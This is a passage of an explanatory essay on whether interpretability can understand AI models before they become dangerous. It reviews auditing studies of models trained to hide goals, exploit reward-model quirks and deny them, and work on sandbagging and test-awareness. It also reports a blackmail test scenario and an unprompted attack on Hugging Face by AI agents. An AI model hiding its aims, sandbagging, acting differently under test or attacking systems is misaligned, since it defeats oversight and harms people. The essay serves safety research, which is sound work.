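These are among the clearest of only a handful of known examples. The true number may be higher, because companies have good reasons to keep such discoveries secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this secrecy when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR was studying research in general,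 not interpretability, but the redactions show how hard it is for outsiders to count discoveries made inside companies.

Soares's argument also assumes that alignment needs at least as much insight as capability does. One critic replied that alignment could need less. Engineers would need to understand a network's algorithms in detail to rewrite it without its waste, but a training method that reliably produces certain broad properties might be enough to make it behave well in new situations.

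So far capabilities have come before understanding, as Soares expected, but they have come mainly from larger networks, more data, and trial and error. As far as we know, insight into how networks work has contributed little. Interpretability therefore looks less dangerous than his argument suggests, although the shortage of time is just as serious.

### A theory's first real test

Soares's other argument would hold even if alignment research had a head start. His example of a theory that broke down in new conditions is Newton's mechanics. Only small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, had hinted at the problem, yet a satellite navigation system that relied on the theory would accumulate an error of about 10 kilometres a day. Scientists normally learn from such failures and try again. Soares fears that they won't be able to with AI, because the decisive test of a theory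 comes when an AI first has a real chance to overpower people.

He compares this to choosing a dictator. A town could let a man called Bob play dictator for a while and watch whether he abused the role. But his neighbours could still beat him up, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he'd do with an army. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing it had real power, but to know whether the deception had worked, they would have to rely on the theory they were trying to test.

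Nobody has counted how often first theories fail, but nuclear physics has examples of both success and failure. The Hiroshima bomb worked even though nobody had tested its full design. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

Soares also draws an analogy to evolution. Someone who trained squirrels to reproduce, he says, couldn't conclude from their success that smarter squirrels would never invent birth control. Quintin Pope rejects the comparison because he thinks evolution and machine learning work so differently that an outcome of one is no guide to the other. His reply weakens the analogy, but anyone relying on a theory based on today's AI would still have to show that it applies to much more capable systems.

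In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Researchers could study the failure, so at least some failures come early enough to learn from. But these agents had no realistic chance of overpowering humanity, and Soares worries about agents that could. Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Researchers may therefore not have many more incidents like this one to learn from.

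### Amodei's race

In his 2025 essay, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and he thought people could influence the result. He urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability, adding that rivals should do so if they didn't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it. He also invited academics and neuroscientists to join the work. Much of it doesn't need huge computers, he argued, and neuroscientists would find it far easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

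Governments could help by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei thought that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach that stage at the same time, when neither would dare to slow down.

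He had some grounds for hope. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it, and now researchers could do both. But although Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. He also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had found only a small number of them, by hand.

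More money and full access to the network should both speed up the work, but they don't guarantee that researchers will have the right ideas. In the microprocessor study, complete access to a chip didn't reveal how it worked. Amodei's best reply to Soares is that partial understanding would still help. Every advance makes some problems easier to find, so researchers could reduce the danger even if they never reach a complete explanation.

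### How fast each side is moving

METR has the most direct recent evidence on the speed of AI progress. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also quotes METR as writing that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

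METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this number. If 80% is right, the speed-up without AI would have been about 1.2 times instead of 1.9. Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant and seldom gave it whole projects. In informal polls, some guessed that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

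Infobae also lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

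Zvi Mowshowitz takes an alarmist view of these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. He also notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released, so people who see only public models would miss it. METR's report is the strongest recent evidence for the alarmists because it suggests that less time remains to understand AI systems, regardless of progress in interpretability.

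Nobody can give a matching growth rate for interpretability. Capability benchmarks have known answers, and developers can run the same test on every new model, but researchers have no known answers for what is inside a large model, and the internals differ with each new model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Nanda's team and Gao, for example, use different standards.

The available figures are therefore hard to compare. By Amodei's numbers, researchers had found perhaps 3% of a model's concepts. Circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, and they scored zero on Gao's strictest tests. If they found twice as many concepts next year, the 3% would double, but the score on Gao's tests might still be zero. Interpretability could therefore appear to be advancing quickly or not at all, depending on the measure.

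### A simple model of the race

Even without a yardstick, it is possible to work out what each side has to believe. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after *a* more doublings of capability, each taking *c* months, and that people need *b* more doublings of understanding, each taking *u* months. Understanding comes in time if

$$b \times u \le a \times c \qquad \text{where } b = \log_2\frac{\text{understanding required}}{\text{understanding now}}$$

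For example, if danger is four doublings away and each takes 6 months, people have 24 months. If they already have a quarter of the understanding they need, it must double twice in that time, or at least once every 12 months. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that people have between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the understanding they need, which would leave about 5.6 to 12.3 doublings.

The table gives the slowest doubling time that would still be fast enough. In the middle column, capability grows twice as fast, as METR's estimate suggests, which leaves 12 months. The last column adds a two-year slowdown to those 12 months.

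| Share of the required understanding people have now | 24 months left | 12 months left | 36 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 1/50 | 4.3 months | 2.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 1/5,000 | 2.0 months | 1.0 month | 2.9 months |

The starting numbers are invented, so the table isn't a forecast, but it shows that the required level of understanding can matter more than the speed of AI progress. A two-year slowdown triples the time allowed for each doubling, while moving from the bottom row to the top one multiplies it by about six. Someone who wants a rough monitor for suspicious behaviour may need only the level in the top row, while someone who wants proof that a model has no hidden aim may need the level in the bottom one. They could agree about every measured rate and still disagree about whether understanding will come in time.

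The level of understanding required may also rise as models grow. If it doubled every time capability doubled, and people's actual understanding doubled at the same rate, they would never get any closer to the goal.

### Putting AI to work on alignment

If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, both take half as long and the outcome stays the same. Optimists who count on AI's help therefore need it to speed up safety research more than capability research.

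The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Its agents, built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched for training methods that would raise a model's scores on safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities. They worked on ten problems in the model's behavior, one at a time, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

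The methods the agents found significantly reduced the problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because an agent optimizing for a score can easily find a trick that raises the score without fixing the problem.

This gives the optimists limited support. The researchers chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can measure success. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing an AI on work that people can't judge for themselves, or getting a model to reveal what it knows. The agents also changed what models did without having to explain why the models had done it, so the result is better evidence about control than about understanding.

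*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites earlier work warning that automated researchers can subtly sandbag (deliberately do worse than they could) and that some alignment tasks may be "unsafe to verify". For instance, the surest way to find out whether an AI would seize power is to give it the opportunity, which is again Soares's problem with Bob.

Interpretability may be particularly hard to automate, because AI agents need a score to improve and interpretability researchers haven't agreed on one. Unless they settle on better tests, AI could speed up capability research, which has plenty of scores, more than interpretability, and so widen the gap between what AI systems can do and how well people understand them. Researchers would also have to decide whether to trust explanations written by an AI.

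### An extra year or two

In 2025 Amodei wrote of AI progress that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By September 2026 he wanted AI progress to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do.

He didn't think a pause would have made sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels and people used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists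 interpretability, testing and more careful operations among the uses he had in mind.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Amodei also linked his plan to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees. The letter and the essay suggest that people inside the industry think time is short, which favours the alarmists' forecast. They also make it a little more likely that interpretability researchers will get more time, though they don't show that the research would then succeed.

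The delays adopted so far are much shorter than a year. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The company also adopted an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the waiting period could grow.

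Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the car would slow only to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and Anthropic could do other work during each one.

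Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from powerful AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe development is possible nor how he would find out that it wasn't. A company can keep a promise to stop only if it can recognise when its models have become unsafe, which is one of the things people want interpretability for.

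A six-week delay makes some difference in a race where, as Amodei points out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It helps interpretability much less. If researchers had a fiftieth of the understanding they need and 12 months left, their understanding would have to double every 2.1 months. Six more weeks would extend that to about 2.4 months, while a two-year slowdown would extend it to 6.4.

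## Results that would favour each side

Nobody will know for years whether understanding came in time, but some results would shift the odds sooner. A result shifts them only if one side expected it more than the other did. The likelihood ratio measures this difference:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result, if research optimists are right})}{P(\text{result, if alarmists are right})}$$

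A person who multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio gets the odds they should hold after seeing the result.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an outside team audits ten models, some of which have a planted goal. The team has a 60% chance of classifying all ten correctly if the optimists are right and a 20% chance if the alarmists are. A perfect score is then three times as likely if the optimists are right, so someone who thought the two views equally likely should move to 3 to 1 in the optimists' favour, a probability of 75%. Someone who began at 1 to 4 against the optimists should move to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the team misclassifies any model, that result is half as likely if the optimists are right (40% against 80%), and the first person should drop from 50% to 33%. An optimist who would count a success as good evidence therefore has to count a failure as evidence against their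 view.

Results like this concern when understanding will come. They say little about how dangerous AI is.

### Four teams and a planted goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether inside access helps. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal, then asked four teams that didn't know the goal to find it.

The goal involved the reward model, a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same design, explain that developers first trained the chatbot on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The developers then taught the chatbot to exploit 47 of these quirks and to hide that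 it was doing so. An auditor had to discover that the chatbot was doing whatever it believed the reward model would score highly, not just notice the chocolate in its recipes.

Three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only chat with the model failed. Some teams also had an SAE, and Neel Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one of these won. One member of that team finished before the others had started work, so the others formed a separate team, which did less well.

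The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't clearly favour white-box access. Someone could have found the fictitious study by searching the data for odd documents, without looking inside the network. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the chatbot, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

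Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without access to the training data, which is better evidence that the activations themselves revealed the goal. However, Anthropic was testing its own tool on its own model, and the planted goal was the same in all three audits, so they are weaker evidence than three separate successes would be.

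### Audits of many models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools on a much wider range of targets. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of an open model from Meta, one behaviour per copy. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model not to confess with one of two methods. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

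| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model, although most chatbot users can't prompt a model in these ways. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, where developers had used documents and the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

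Even when white-box tools succeeded, other tools usually did too. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent with ordinary chat noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. An SAE raised the figure to 8, but two of the outside tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent could usually work out from this how the model treated them.

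These figures measure the agent as well as the tool. In one case, an SAE showed features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents might make better use of the same evidence.

Auditors can also fail badly when they have access to a model's activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* a team that tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one model correctly, and only two once it could also train the models.

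The way developers plant a flaw affects how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that, among models with planted biases, audits from outside succeeded more often on models whose outputs stated the bias more often (correlation 0.79). How well a planted bias had passed the researchers' checks also predicted how much both outside and inside tools revealed about it. A high success rate may therefore mean that the flaw was easy to find.

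Karvonen and colleagues suggest why SAEs and similar tools do well in these games but did not help predict ordinary behaviour in the team's own tests. Narrow training leaves traces that look out of place. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the conversation, such as a misleading name in a piece of code, so nothing looks out of place.

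### What system cards report

AI companies publish a report called a system card with many new models, and some now include analyses of the model's internals. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes steering the model away from its awareness of being tested, and concludes that this awareness influenced some of the model's behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, an outside summary, reports that SAE features related to testing, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often as training went on.

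When researchers suppressed Sonnet's awareness of being tested, it still behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models, and typically better. Its good test results therefore did not come only from recognising the tests. But Anthropic did not know how the suppression affected behaviour, and noted in the card that deception isn't needed to explain the effect, since signs of a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The features also accounted for only a small part of the variation in behaviour from one attempt to the next.

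Much of this required little understanding. Sonnet sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so anyone reading its answers could have raised the question. Suppressing the awareness did require access to activations, but Nanda (2025) emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method was crude. By his account, the researchers subtracted the difference between the activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking to a real user. He says the field's long effort to reverse-engineer networks contributed nothing useful here. A developer without access to activations could have tried making the tests more realistic, which the card also recommends.

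In 2026, Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 with several tools, including SAE features, attribution graphs and networks trained to answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their translations of the model's activations to look for signs that it suspected a test without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus didn't blackmail him. In one transcript, it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the translation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

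The team found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it might be in a test. For comparison, the tool flagged two of 50 coding sessions from real use, and both were conversations about designing tests. But it missed cases on the blackmail test, where it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's own words did, apparently because the team translated only 50 words or parts of words from each long response.

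Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that other methods might work too, such as using a linear probe to look for the same awareness or asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer their tool to asking because a model might work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons, but they don't show that the tool is more accurate than a probe.

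Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, internal signs suggested the model had considered whether it was being tested.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the explanations published by Fraser-Taliente's team could be found without looking inside the model. They described four behaviours, such as answering English prompts in Russian, to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. For all four behaviours, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10. Coming up with the right idea took little effort, so a tool for looking inside would be more valuable if it could show which idea is true.

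### Five tests still to pass

In a good test, researchers fix their prediction in advance, let someone else choose the cases, and compare the result with that of the best outside method. The table lists five results that would be stronger evidence than another successful demonstration.

| Test | Present reading | What a pass would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a small language model completely | A few circuits in weight-sparse models, and a score of zero on the strictest measures of faithfulness | Full understanding is possible |
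| Replace a learned part with hand-written code, without loss | Nearly achieved in a network that adds, but far off in language models | People have correctly identified what the parts do |
| Predict behaviour in unseen situations from internals alone | A few narrow successes, and no benefit from three tools in a broad test | Enough understanding can come in time |
| Carry an explanation over to another architecture | Mixed results even among transformers, with transfer beyond them still an open problem for Barez and colleagues | A science of minds in general |
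| Derive the exponents of scaling laws before training | A close match on two collections of text, when data are the limiting factor | A theory of training |

A complete account of a small model would seriously weaken Dan Hendrycks's view that short explanations must leave out too much. It would hardly change the view of Nate Soares, who already thinks understanding is possible but doubts that it will come in time. The time needed to explain a model would matter more to him. If one model took a team three years to explain and another ten times as large took six months, his forecast would look much weaker. Deriving a scaling exponent would be a success for theory, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether a particular model had a hidden goal.

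Replacing a part with code gives an exact score. Researchers measure the model's loss with the original part, with the part fixed at its average value, and with the code in its place:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{code}}}{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If fixing an attention head at its average raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, and replacing the head with code brings the loss down to 3.08, the code has recovered 20% of the increase. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older online dialogue, estimates 10 to 20% for code that does only the basic copying of induction heads. It also discusses a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words. A loose description of what this head does accounted for 77% of its effect, and a more specific one for 30 to 40%.

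They disagreed about how high the score has to be. One thought that explanations of large models need to recover about 99%. On this measure, even GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance, so an explanation that recovers 90% might explain only what weak models can also do. The other replied that the differences that matter for safety probably come from a few crucial places, not from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. One of them suggested a test that avoids this problem. Researchers would add an explanation from a large model to a small one and check whether the small model then gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a task where the two differ greatly.

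Predicting new behaviour is the test closest to the definition of white-box understanding. Karvonen and colleagues found that their three tools did not improve predictions for predictors from any of three companies, even when they allowed more tool calls. They also trained models on the results of earlier experiments to predict their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but another model trained on the same results predicted the models' behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that they were using information about their own internals.

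This result has limits. All three tools read activations, and tracing circuits or analysing weights might work better. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from changing the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. And nobody knows how many of the effects anyone could have predicted.

### What would favour the alarmists

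If research stopped becoming more rigorous despite more effort, that would count against the optimists. Suppose hand-written code recovered 40% of the effect of typical parts, and the figure stayed there while several teams doubled their staff and tried different methods. If one team reached a plateau, it might only have chosen a poor method, but unrelated methods stopping at the same level would suggest a real limit. No such trend is visible yet on the strictest measures, because every score is still zero. That leaves experts' judgement, and Nanda and Leo Gao of OpenAI have drawn opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence.

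Explanations that get worse as models grow would also count against the optimists, particularly if the method and the measure stayed the same. The evidence from the translated activations is mixed. Among three Claude models, the reconstructions were least accurate for Opus 4.6, the most capable, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of how informative they were. The training differed between the models, so this isn't a clean comparison.

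Audits have already missed planted goals. In the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat. Planted goals tend to leave traces that natural ones might not, so missing them is a bad sign. But developers had trained these models not to confess, which could make them harder to audit than a model that acquired a bad goal by accident. It would be worse for the optimists if a team with the weights, the training data and plenty of time confidently declared a model safe when it had a planted goal, and worse still if such mistakes became more common as models improved.

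### What both sides can claim

A striking explanation of one selected example is weak evidence that a method works widely. Suppose researchers try a method on 100 prompts and publish the best result. If the method works on a quarter of all prompts, they are almost certain to have at least one success to show. If it works on only 2%, they still have an 87% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, so the published example barely helps to distinguish the two cases. The success rate on prompts chosen at random, or by a critic, would be much stronger evidence.

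Both sides can also cite as evidence the discovery that Claude recognises tests. Optimists can say that researchers found the problem before release and used their access to the model's internals to measure its effects. Alarmists can say that the model behaved differently when tested and that its developer couldn't explain the mechanism. To separate the two views, researchers could use what they find inside a model to forecast how it will behave after release, then check the forecast. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 warns that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough to be confident about how it behaves in the real world.
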